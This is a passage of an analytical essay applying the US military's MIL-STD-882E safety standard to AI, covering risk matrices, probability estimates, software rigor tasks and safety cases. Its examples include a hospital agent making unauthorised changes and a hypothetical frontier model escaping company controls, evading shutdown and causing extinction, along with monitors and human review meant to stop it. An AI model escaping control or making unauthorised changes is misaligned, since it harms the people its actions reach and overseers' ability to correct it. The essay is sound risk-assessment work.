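| It gets past the company's controls | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| Nobody manages to shut it down afterwards | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Everyone dies as a result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
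| All four | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 64 |

The optimist rates the outcome Improbable and the pessimist rates it Probable. Their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 150,000, although they differ by at most a factor of 50 on any one step. Multiplying the steps turns moderate disagreements into an enormous one, so the final figure deserves little trust. The exercise is still useful because it shows where the two disagree. They disagree most about whether the successor would try to escape, and the company can at least run experiments on that.

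The method can bias estimates downward. An assessor who splits the scenario into ten steps and is reluctant to put any of them above 90% will get at most 35%, however likely the outcome really is. People also tend to forget that the steps are linked. For example, a system clever enough to get past the controls is also more likely to avoid being shut down. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize published attempts to quantify AI risk because they tend to neglect such dependencies.

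Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, review several tools that would help. In structured expert elicitation, specialists give estimates under set rules, and the organisers check how well calibrated the specialists are. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each step from its range of uncertainty, repeats this thousands of times, and produces a spread of results instead of a single figure. A Bayesian network represents which events make others more likely. Wisakanto and colleagues use a variant of the Delphi technique, in which assessors estimate independently, then compare their reasoning where their estimates differ widely. If they still disagree, they use the highest estimate to guard against underestimation.

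These tools help assessors organise their judgment, but they can't supply missing data. When Wisakanto and colleagues described their method, the accompanying workbook was still an alpha version in initial user testing, so there was no record of whether its estimates were accurate. There will never be such a record for extinction, though a company could check its assessors' estimates for the earlier steps, such as how often a model tries to get around a restriction.

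Frontier safety frameworks mostly avoid estimating likelihood by using capability thresholds. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what defences are in place. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, stated as a likelihood and a severity, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and use those as thresholds for everyday decisions. They think risk estimates are too unreliable for now for companies to base launch decisions directly on them.

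For example, the company might tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the successor escapes and can't be recovered. Its engineers might judge that this limit holds only while the successor fails a certain test of copying itself to outside servers. If the successor passed, stronger controls would apply. The engineers still have to make the uncertain estimate, but they make it in advance, when nobody is waiting to launch, and outsiders can see what limit the test is meant to protect. Under 882E, by contrast, somebody has to estimate, at the time of the signature, the remaining risk.

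### How far the experts disagree

If the company asked outside experts about extinction, it would get a very wide range of answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

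Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. The survey is older than the current generation of models, and people who publish on AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

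Under the example figures, 0.38% is Occasional, 3% and 5% are Probable, and 10% is Frequent. A Catastrophic hazard is High risk at all three levels, so on this reading the experts' disagreement would not change who has to sign.

The exposure matters here as well. The superforecasters' 0.38% covered the 78 years to 2100. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is Remote, and the risk drops from High to Serious. If 50 frontier models came out each year and each took an equal share, the figure for one model would be just under one in a million. That is Improbable, which makes the risk Medium, and a program manager could accept it. Every developer could do the same calculation and get the same result, while the total stayed at 0.38%. An even split across models is also unrealistic, since the most capable ones presumably carry most of the danger.

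### Choosing what to write in the log

The company can assign a probability level to the agent hazard. It has measured about 73 unauthorised changes a year but is unsure how many of them are fatal. If the share is between one in a hundred and one in three, the company should expect between 0.7 and 24 fatal mishaps a year, and the level is Frequent across that whole range. The scale is so coarse that an estimate wrong by a factor of ten is often good enough. The same is true for other AI failures that happen often, leave a trace in the logs and cause harm in a way people understand, such as leaks of customer data.

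For some hazards, the company can only estimate a range of probability levels. The milder version of loss of control, in which engineers find and delete the escaped copy, is one example. The company can stage opportunities to escape and measure how often the successor takes them and how often the monitors notice, but it has to guess how much the successor's behaviour changes outside the tests. For misuse, the company can test whether a model helps with an attack but doesn't know how many people will try one. In such cases it might enter "Remote to Probable" and give its reasons for each end of the range.

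Even a range is of little use for extinction, since informed people could defend anything from Improbable to Frequent. The standard has no level for "unknown". Under the standard, engineers without data use the table's written descriptions, so they would have to choose between "unlikely, but possible" and "so unlikely" that one can assume it won't happen. Staff who wanted to launch would choose the second description, and nobody could prove them wrong.

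The company should add an "unknown" level and record the competing estimates beside it. To decide who signs, it could assume that the highest estimate backed by a serious argument is correct, much as Wisakanto and colleagues do when their assessors can't agree. Like the extra severity category, this would send the extinction entry to a senior official every time. That would take only a few hours of the official's time, though some will still call it excessive for a danger that may turn out to be negligible.

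## Reading a risk level from the matrix

Once engineers have rated a hazard's severity and probability, they look up its risk level in a matrix. The two ratings form a code, so a Catastrophic hazard (category 1) with a Remote probability (level D) is 1D. The Department of Defense assigns a level to every code:

| | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
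| Frequent (A) | 1A: High | 2A: High | 3A: Serious | 4A: Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1B: High | 2B: High | 3B: Serious | 4B: Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1C: High | 2C: Serious | 3C: Medium | 4C: Low |
| Remote (D) | 1D: Serious | 2D: Medium | 3D: Medium | 4D: Low |
| Improbable (E) | 1E: Medium | 2E: Medium | 3E: Medium | 4E: Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

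So 1D is a Serious risk, which an official at the level of the program executive officer has to accept after the user representative has agreed. The codes replaced a single number from 1 to 20, according to a 2012 briefing for the NDIA, the American defense industry's association. They are more useful because they show severity and probability separately. Both 3A and 1D are Serious, but anyone reading the log can tell that 3A is a frequent minor injury and 1D is a rare death.

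The program manager accepts both Medium and Low risks, so the matrix sorts hazards among only three officials. For the agent hazard, any of the three could end up signing, depending on the exposure the company chooses:

| Exposure | Expected fatal mishaps | Code | Level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.00000001 | 1E | Medium | Program manager |
| One hour of the whole service | 0.00083 | 1D | Serious | Program executive officer's level |
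| The whole service for a year | 7.3 | 1A | High | Component acquisition executive |

Fixing the exposure in advance would settle who signs, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know the matrix may lean, even unconsciously, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from management. The company could ask its engineers only for a number and have somebody else look up the level, but anyone who has used the matrix a few times will remember its boundaries.

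### Very different risks at the same level

The Remote level covers every probability from one in a million to just under one in 1,000. Two Catastrophic hazards with probabilities of 9 in 10,000 and 2 in a million both fall in cell 1D and are rated Serious, although the first is 450 times as likely. The Ministry of Defence notes that when each band on both scales covers a factor of ten, the risk within one cell varies by a factor of 100. In cell 1D, the probability alone varies by a factor of 1,000, and the severity has no upper limit.

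A third Catastrophic hazard, at 1.1 in 1,000, is High, although it is only 22% more likely than the first. Suppose the company can afford one improvement. It could reduce the third hazard to 9 in 10,000, which would prevent 2 mishaps in every 10,000 exposures and allow an official one level lower to sign. Or it could reduce the first hazard to 2 in a million, which would prevent almost 9 mishaps in every 10,000 exposures but not change who must sign. A manager who would rather not deal with senior officials has a reason to choose to reduce the third hazard.

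There is some experimental evidence that people do this even without such a reason. Matrices usually have coloured cells, and *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision‐making and risk perception?*, by Proto and collaborators, reports randomised studies of the colours' effects. According to a passage from the paper reproduced on the web page *Color and Risk Evaluation*, people may be tempted to choose a risk reduction that crosses a colour boundary even when it isn't the better option. The effect was not consistent across levels of impact, so the evidence is fairly weak.

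### Thirty Serious risks

Engineers look up hazards in the matrix one at a time. Suppose that the log contains thirty independent Catastrophic hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a mishap. Each is Remote, and therefore Serious. The chance that at least one of them causes a mishap is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

A single hazard with a probability of 3 in 1,000 would be rated Occasional, which makes its risk High. But if the same risk is split across thirty entries, each rated below High, the component acquisition executive doesn't have to sign anything. Accumulated risk has been a concern on the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors.

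A team can also lower the level of sign-off it needs by splitting one hazard into several. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and notes that no single level of detail is correct for defining a safety issue. If the company logged the agent hazard separately for each of its 500 hospitals, each entry would have about 0.015 expected mishaps a year and would still be High. If it also distinguished 15 kinds of hospital system, such as drug records and operating schedules, it would have 7,500 entries averaging just under one expected mishap in 1,000 years each, which is Serious. The company might have a good reason for the split, since different systems need different safeguards.

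Risk levels can't be added together, so a rule for cumulative risk would have to add the numbers behind them. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard under which one can't define a particular number of low risks as equivalent to a medium risk.

1. Fix one exposure for the whole log, such as a year of service to every customer.
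2. For each severity category, add the expected mishaps from all open hazards, including those that somebody has already accepted.
3. Look up the total in the matrix as if it were a single hazard, and have the official for that level accept it. Other officials still accept the individual entries.
4. Repeat this whenever an entry is added or changes.

For example, if the existing Catastrophic hazards add up to 8 in 10,000 and a new one adds 3 in 10,000, the new hazard is only Serious on its own, but the total of 11 in 10,000 is High. Adding the probabilities gives the expected number of mishaps even if the hazards are not independent. If all thirty hazards in the earlier example had the same cause, the chance of any mishap might be as low as 1 in 10,000, but thirty mishaps would then happen together, so the expected number would still be 0.003.

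The main drawback is that the total for any large product will probably always be High, and an official who signs the same total every month may stop reading it. It would help to show the official the figure itself and how much it has changed. Hazards of unknown probability can't go into the sum, so the company would have to list them beside it. The company could also get around the rule by dividing one product into several, which is a reason to add up the risks from everything the same people are exposed to.

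### Cox's analysis

The best-known critique of risk matrices, risk analyst Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Many pairs get the same rating even though their risks are very different, and in some pairs the smaller risk gets the higher rating. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because a manager would do better by choosing at random.

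This last result sounds implausible, but a small example shows how it happens. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Cox's version, which uses a matrix with two rows and two columns and defines risk as frequency multiplied by severity. Let both run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. Two low ratings make a Low risk, and one high and one low make a Medium risk. Now suppose that the frequency and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75:

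| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Matrix level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Under this assumption, every Medium hazard is a smaller risk than every Low one, so the matrix always ranks the two in the wrong order. A perfect relationship like this is unrealistic, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect a weaker version in many or most uses of matrices, because people work hardest to make the worst outcomes rare. AI hazards probably follow the same pattern, with many small errors and a few possible disasters.

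*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells another of Cox's examples, based on edition C of the military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are arguably Frequent, but the first is Negligible in severity and is rated Medium, while the second is Marginal or Critical and is rated High. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

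The same thing could happen to the company under edition E. If the agent made 1,000 small errors a day that each cost a customer $50, the hazard would be Negligible in severity and Frequent in probability. That makes it a Medium risk, although it would cost $18 million a year. An error that destroyed $200,000 of data once a year would be a Serious risk, even though it would cost about a ninetieth as much.

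Cox then asked what a sensible matrix would have to look like. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk at the top level is greater than every risk at the bottom level.
- **Betweenness:** a gradual rise in both probability and severity can't take a hazard from the bottom level to the top without passing through a level in between.
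- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get equal ratings, at least at the top and bottom levels. (No matrix can manage this everywhere, because lines of equal risk are curves and cells are rectangles.)

Cox proved that if a matrix meets all three conditions, every cell in its least likely row and its least severe column must have the lowest level, and no cell in the next row or column can have the highest level. A three-by-three matrix with three levels can therefore have only one arrangement of those levels.

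The edition E matrix meets the first two conditions if one multiplies its dollar thresholds by the example probabilities. The expected loss is at least $10,000 for every High risk and under $1,000 for every Low one, and a whole column separates the High cells from the Low ones. The matrix is better in this respect than many published ones. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in a review of the oil industry's matrices coloured the cells inconsistently.

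But the matrix doesn't have the pattern the theorem requires, because five cells in the Improbable row and the Negligible column are Medium instead of Low. A Critical and Improbable hazard is rated Medium with an expected loss of under $10, while a Negligible and Occasional one is rated Low with an expected loss of up to $1,000. The program manager accepts both risks, so the difference in rating doesn't change who signs.

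The first condition also leaves out the middle levels. A 90% chance of losing $90,000 is a Medium risk, with an expected loss of $81,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million is a High risk, with an expected loss of $10,000. Here the two risks do need different signatures, and the more senior official gets the one with the smaller expected loss. One could defend this by arguing that an organisation may reasonably fear one enormous loss more than a string of small ones, but then the matrix reflects a preference as well as a measurement.

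The theorem's pattern would be unsuitable for extinction risks because it would rate every Improbable hazard Low, even a Catastrophic one. That is reasonable on Cox's severity scale, which has a maximum, but the military standard's Catastrophic category has no upper limit.

### What the defenders say

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that matrices direct decision-makers to the biggest risks and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but objects that they studied poorly defined matrices without the information people would use with them. This only partly answers the critics, because Edition E's matrix is reasonably well defined and still gives the same level to two hazards whose probabilities differ by a factor of 450.

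Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still separated the Medium infections from the Low ones correctly, although risks within the Low level differed by a factor of 1,000. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions. The results are mildly reassuring at best, because the researchers judged severity themselves and twelve infections are a small sample.

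Experiments on whether different people would put the same hazard in the same cell are hard to find. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote mentions "significant variation between raters" but gives no figure in that passage. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011), a Naval Postgraduate School paper, describes research finding that people attach very different meanings to the words for probability categories and treat probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero.

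That would be a serious problem for 882E, because Occasional, Remote and Improbable all lie below 1%, and the choice among them determines whether a Catastrophic hazard is rated High, Serious or Medium. The company could measure the problem by having several engineers separately rate the same twenty hazard descriptions and counting how often their ratings would send a hazard to different officials.

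### Routing decisions and ranking dangers

A developer might want the matrix only to decide who signs off on a risk. Other organisations use matrices this way. The Ministry of Defence lists choosing the right level of management as one use of a matrix, and the New Zealand government guidance *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* (Digital.govt.nz) tells senior managers to document who may accept risk at each level.

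With some changes, the matrix is good enough for deciding who must accept a risk. Differences within a level matter less because the same official signs either way, provided that the official also sees the estimate. Rating a hazard too low is the worse error, because it could let a junior manager accept the risk of a disaster, while rating it too high takes up a few hours of a senior person's time. The company should therefore use the higher level whenever the plausible range crosses a boundary. It should also apply a rule for cumulative risk.

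The New Zealand guidance also requires that the lowest probability on the scale be acceptable for the highest impact, since otherwise every activity with that impact would exceed the organisation's appetite for risk. Extinction may not meet this condition, because many people would not accept even a chance just under one in a million. This is another reason to send every extinction entry to the top, whatever its estimated probability.

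However, the company shouldn't use the matrix to rank hazards when deciding where to spend money. Suppose a fixed budget could eliminate either one Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 2 in 1,000, which is High, or twenty with a probability of 5 in 10,000 each, which are Serious. The twenty add up to 10 in 1,000, so eliminating them prevents five times as many mishaps. Cox concluded that effective spending can't be based on a matrix's categories, and Krisper recommends replacing matrices with numerical ranges and simulations. The company has enough data to follow this advice for the agent hazard and others like it.

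It doesn't for extinction, but a rough comparison is still possible. The agent hazard kills an expected 7.3 people a year. Extinction would kill 8 billion, so its expected toll is larger if its annual chance is above roughly one in a billion. People who disagree about whether that chance is one in a million or one in a hundred can still agree that extinction is the bigger danger, at least by this measure.

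They might still disagree about how much to spend on each, because that depends on what the money would achieve. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, advises against taking time to decide whether a probability should be scored 3 or 4. It recommends working out how an accident could unfold and checking that the controls meant to stop it are adequate and reliable.

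## Requiring more rigorous checks where probability is unknown

The military does not expect engineers to assign software a probability level as they would for a valve or a fuel line. According to MIL-STD-882E, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from historical data. Developers usually write software for one application, so engineers have no failure records from identical older programs. Civil aviation takes much the same position. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, to the effect that engineers can't quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures.

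When engineers can't estimate how likely software is to fail, they decide how thoroughly to check it based on how much control it has and how bad a mishap it could cause. If they leave the checks unfinished, the gap counts as a risk, and an official has to accept it.

### Five degrees of control

Engineers begin by putting each software function into one of five control categories. The examples here are for the hospital agent.

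| Control category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (1) | Acts, and nothing can reliably catch and stop a mistake in time | Deletes files at once |
| Semi-autonomous (2) | Acts, but an independent mechanism has time to step in | Deletes files after an hour's delay, while a separate program looks for databases in clinical use |
| Redundant fault tolerant (3) | Issues commands that a separate "control entity" must complete, with redundant safeguards for each hazardous condition | Proposes each deletion to an administrator, and the wards have a second source of drug doses |
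| Influential (4) | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Reports how full the disks are |
| No safety impact (5) | Controls nothing and reports nothing that safety depends on | Drafts the staff newsletter |

A category describes one function in its setting, so the same model can have functions in all five. The definitions mostly concern control over hardware, so a company that adopts the categories should extend them to any other system on which people's safety depends, such as a drug database.

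The successor writes code and runs experiments on the company's own servers. It belongs in category 1, or in category 2 if an independent mechanism would detect an escape and stop it in time. The intervention has to be "predetermined", so a plan to work out a response during an escape wouldn't count.

### From control to checking

The control category and the severity category together give the software criticality index:

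| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the depth of analysis and testing the software needs:

| Index | Required tasks | Risk level if they are unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
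| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety | None |

A low index means the software needs a lot of checking, not that its design is bad. Programs can find more detailed guidance on carrying out the tasks in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), by the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities.

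A hospital patient could die, so the agent has index 1 whether it acts alone or an independent program could stop it in time. Adding that program may save lives but doesn't reduce the required checks. If an administrator must complete each command and redundant safeguards exist, the index becomes 2 and engineers no longer have to analyse the code. At the shoe shop, where the worst outcome is Negligible, the same agent acting alone has index 4 and needs only safety testing.

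The extinction entry has index 1 whether the successor is in category 1 or 2. To reach index 2, the company would need a person to complete every command the successor issues, which would remove most of the benefit of letting it run experiments.

When tasks are unfinished, the program manager can either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the official for that risk level can accept the risk. For index 1, that official is the component acquisition executive.

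For extinction, a guess of just under one in a million makes the risk Medium in the ordinary matrix, but this default rule keeps the rating at High or above while any index 1 task is unfinished. If the company finishes the tasks, the results go into the ordinary risk assessment as evidence, and engineers again have to judge how likely the mishap is. A company that found an easy way to finish the tasks could therefore go back to guessing.

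### Twenty thousand approvals a day

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), who work on weapon safety for the US Navy, recommend category 3 as the goal for any software, including AI, that could cause a Catastrophic mishap. They regard it as the safest category available to software that controls important equipment or supplies safety-critical information. The obvious way for an AI agent to reach category 3 is to have a person approve each command.

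Suppose one task in a hundred includes a command that could affect patients. At 2 million tasks a day, 20,000 commands would need approval. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each and never takes a break can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so the job needs 21 people. The agent attempts about 73 unauthorised changes a year, or one in every 100,000 of these commands. Each reviewer would therefore see an unauthorised one roughly every 104 working days, and on the other days should approve every command.

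People are poor at this kind of work. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Khlaaf adds that AI developers have used a "human in the loop" to shift accountability, often without specifying the person's role. Possible roles include correcting errors, slowing the process down and taking responsibility for the result, though taking responsibility alone does not make a mishap less likely.

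Even an alert reviewer isn't enough for category 3, which is defined for systems that have redundant sources of safety information and can recover if the software fails. If the reviewer sees only the agent's own description of a command ("remove unused files"), the only source is the software being checked. The screen would also have to show, from an independent source, what the database is for and who used it last.

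The company could test whether its reviewers justify the category by planting harmful commands in the queue. If they caught all of 300 realistic planted commands, the share they miss would be below about 1% by the 3/n rule, and fewer than one of the 73 real harmful commands would get through each year. Reviewers also stay more alert when they see harmful commands more often, so the company would have to keep planting them after the test. Airports similarly project fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage.

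A better solution is probably to ask for far fewer approvals. The standard doesn't define "control entity", so it seems an ordinary program could serve as one, blocking any change to a clinical system and referring only rare exceptions to a person.

### Analysing what nobody wrote

Checking design and code makes sense for ordinary software because its failures are systematic. If two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at once, the fault stays until somebody changes the design, and a careful reader may find it before it hurts anyone. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts, by contrast, often fail at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate.

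Khlaaf wrote in March 2023 that a trained model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Many of the usual techniques for checking software therefore don't transfer to models, including static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal verification (proving mathematically that code meets a specification). Equivalents for models did not exist or were still being developed. Khlaaf nevertheless recommended 882E as a basis for AI risk assessment, because it covers the behaviour of whole systems as well as the failure of parts.

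The company could do some of the index 1 tasks for its agent. Engineers can analyse requirements, such as a rule that the agent must not shut down a system in clinical use without authorisation. They can also analyse the architecture around the model, including the tools it can use, the passwords it holds and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

Requirements are hard to trace into a trained model. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out a rule. Training a model to follow that rule adjusts billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned, and nobody can reliably identify which ones enforce it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) attributes the same difficulty in aircraft systems to complexity, lack of transparency, randomness and scale.

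Engineers can read the code that operates a model, but it reveals very little. A single harmless prompt runs most of that code, so a test that runs every line proves almost nothing about how the model behaves. For index 1, engineers would normally also measure modified condition/decision coverage, which shows whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the result by itself. An AI agent's code could score 100% on this measure, and engineers would still not know when the agent might delete a database. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that the full set of tasks would probably be impossible for an AI function with a potentially Catastrophic outcome.

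Other researchers found that more of the existing methods carry over. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examined the software techniques in the main safety standard for cars. About 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to machine learning, but engineers could use the rest directly or with changes. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes how developers could meet many of the aviation standard's objectives, partly by writing requirements for the surrounding system in ordinary text. But it covers only Level D, the second-lowest of aviation's five levels, where a failure has minor effects. Under 882E, software like that would usually need only testing, so these results don't help much with index 1.

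### The argument for an automatic High rating

Applied literally, these rules would make a frontier model a High risk wherever it acts on its own and could kill someone:

1. The model acts without a separate control entity completing each command, so it is in category 1 or 2.
2. Its actions could cause a death, so the severity is Catastrophic.
3. Category 1 or 2 with Catastrophic severity gives index 1, which requires analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code.
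4. Nobody can finish the design and code analysis for a trained model.
5. Unfinished tasks at index 1 make the risk High.

The company could avoid the first premise by having someone complete each command, but customers buy agents largely to avoid doing that themselves. The change also wouldn't help much, because at index 2 the design analysis would still be unfinished, which makes the risk Serious. The US Air Force is stricter at AEDC, a test complex, where its May 2026 supplement treats Serious risks as High.

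Whether the second premise is true depends on the customer. An agent that works only for shoe shops might never be able to kill anyone, so the argument applies to uses of a model rather than to the model itself. But a general-purpose agent on general sale will reach hospitals and power companies unless the developer prevents it. Anyone who thinks the successor's escape could lead to even one death would also accept the premise for the successor.

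The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. The standard's definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions, so it covers the trained numbers, which determine nearly everything the model does. A developer could argue that the code analysis is finished because its engineers have read every line of the code that trains and runs the model, but that reading leaves out the trained numbers.

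A human administrator might delete the same database, and nobody analyses the design of an administrator. But hospitals have long experience of what administrators get wrong, and a mistake by one doesn't mean that thousands of others will make it at the same time.

A more practical objection is that a rule is useless if it gives the same answer every time. This one would give the same rating to a mediocre model in charge of a ventilator and to that model's successor, because it measures how little engineers know, not how dangerous the system is. But it does distinguish a hospital's model from a shoe shop's, and ignorance about a system that could kill people is a good enough reason to require a senior person's signature. The company would still need another way to decide which High risks to work on first.

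The best way to avoid the High rating is to change the tasks. As with the severity table, a military department or agency can approve alternatives, and the appendix advises that they be at least as demanding as the originals. If someone in authority approved a list of tasks suited to trained models, a developer could complete them.

### The Pentagon's unfinished list

The Air Force tried to include such a list in a draft of edition F as early as January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reproduces the draft's cover letter, which said that software safety had long assumed deterministic software and that edition E's guidance on AI was "woefully lacking". The drafters planned a separate criticality matrix and index for AI but had finished neither.

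The Navy's ordnance safety office funded the most concrete attempt. The researchers invented a system of two robots that deliver hazardous packages, in which giving a package to the wrong person would be Catastrophic, and used it to work out what a safety engineer should ask. They produced fourteen tasks, by Green's count, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) lists many of the questions about requirements. Developers must justify using AI at all, since ordinary code would do if, for instance, the training data already contained every input the system will meet. They must also explain why the function needs its level of autonomy rather than a lower one, and say whether an outsider will review the training data.

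The company could answer these questions for the hospital agent, and the question about autonomy might lead it to remove permissions the agent doesn't need. The questions are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Nagy's method requires comparing the training data with the conditions of use, but the agent's training data include much of the internet, and customers use the agent in ways the company has never thought of.

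Other military offices have been working on the problem separately. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reports that the Army's aviation and missile safety office had begun revising its software regulation, including its criteria for control and rigor, to cover AI. A Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems (2025) warns that small changes in input, opaque models and frequent updates make it hard to generalise from particular tests. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Better testing is welcome, but index 1 requires the analyses because testing isn't enough. In January, DefenseScoop (2026) found that the AI assurance web page of the Pentagon's AI office still read "coming soon".

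### What could stand in for the tasks

A frontier developer that adopted the procedure would have to write its own list. It already runs evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves when researchers give it a chance to misbehave. These could satisfy the requirement for in-depth safety testing, but they can't replace the design and code analysis, because index 1 requires both. Evaluations also have the same limits as other tests on what a clean result can prove.

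Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, comes closest to code analysis. If researchers could explain all of a model's mechanisms, an engineer could look for any that would lead it to delete databases, but nobody can yet explain a large model that completely. Current tools identify some of the concepts active inside a model as it works, but this partial view can't show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

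Such a tool would be more useful to the company as a safeguard than as an analysis. A monitor that reads the successor's internal activity and stops suspicious actions could help move the successor from category 1 to category 2. But the index would still be 1, and the code analysis would still be unfinished.

Engineers can finish the analysis for the ordinary software around the model and go further than the standard requires. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument, verified by a computer, that a program has a certain property for every possible input. The company could prove that no command from the agent reaches the drug database without a valid approval code. The proof would cover every command a clever system might try, which testing could never do. AI models can now write many such proofs, making them much more practical than they used to be.

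The proof wouldn't stop the agent from persuading an administrator to issue the code. It would also help less with the successor, whose job is to write software that the company installs outside the container.

A safety case could combine all this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with a main claim, supporting claims and evidence for each. For the agent, the main claim might be that it can't interrupt the supply of drug doses. One supporting claim would be that it can't change the database, backed by the proof, and another would be that the wards can get doses elsewhere, backed by a drill. Nobody would have to explain how the model works internally, because the argument would hold however the model behaved.

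This approach has drawn some military interest. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based process for AI assurance in the Defense Department. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) combines the Navy's rigor tasks with AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. The combination is meant to let a commander check whether the argument still holds in a new place, for example by asking whether conditions there resemble the training data, and whether weak rigor undermines any part of the argument.

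A safety case is less reliable when the people who write it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer's staff could easily make the same assumption about a model they have used for months. The company should therefore count a safety case as finished index 1 work only if people who don't depend on the launch have tried to find flaws in it.

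Even then, it is hard to see how the tasks for the successor could be completed. An argument that the successor can't escape has to cover everything a very capable system might try, and an argument that it wouldn't want to escape relies on the analysis that nobody can do, so the extinction entry should stay at High.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks also trigger precautions without a probability estimate, and some developers default to stricter safeguards when they are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

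Capability thresholds and the military standard identify different hazards. A weak model that directly controls an infusion pump would cross no capability threshold, yet it has a software criticality index of 1, which calls for the most rigorous checks. A highly capable model that only answers questions might cross the threshold for biological weapons, but its control category would be 3 at most, so the military table would require fewer checks. Crossing a capability threshold also leads to safeguards, whereas the standard's default rule leads to someone signing to accept the risk.

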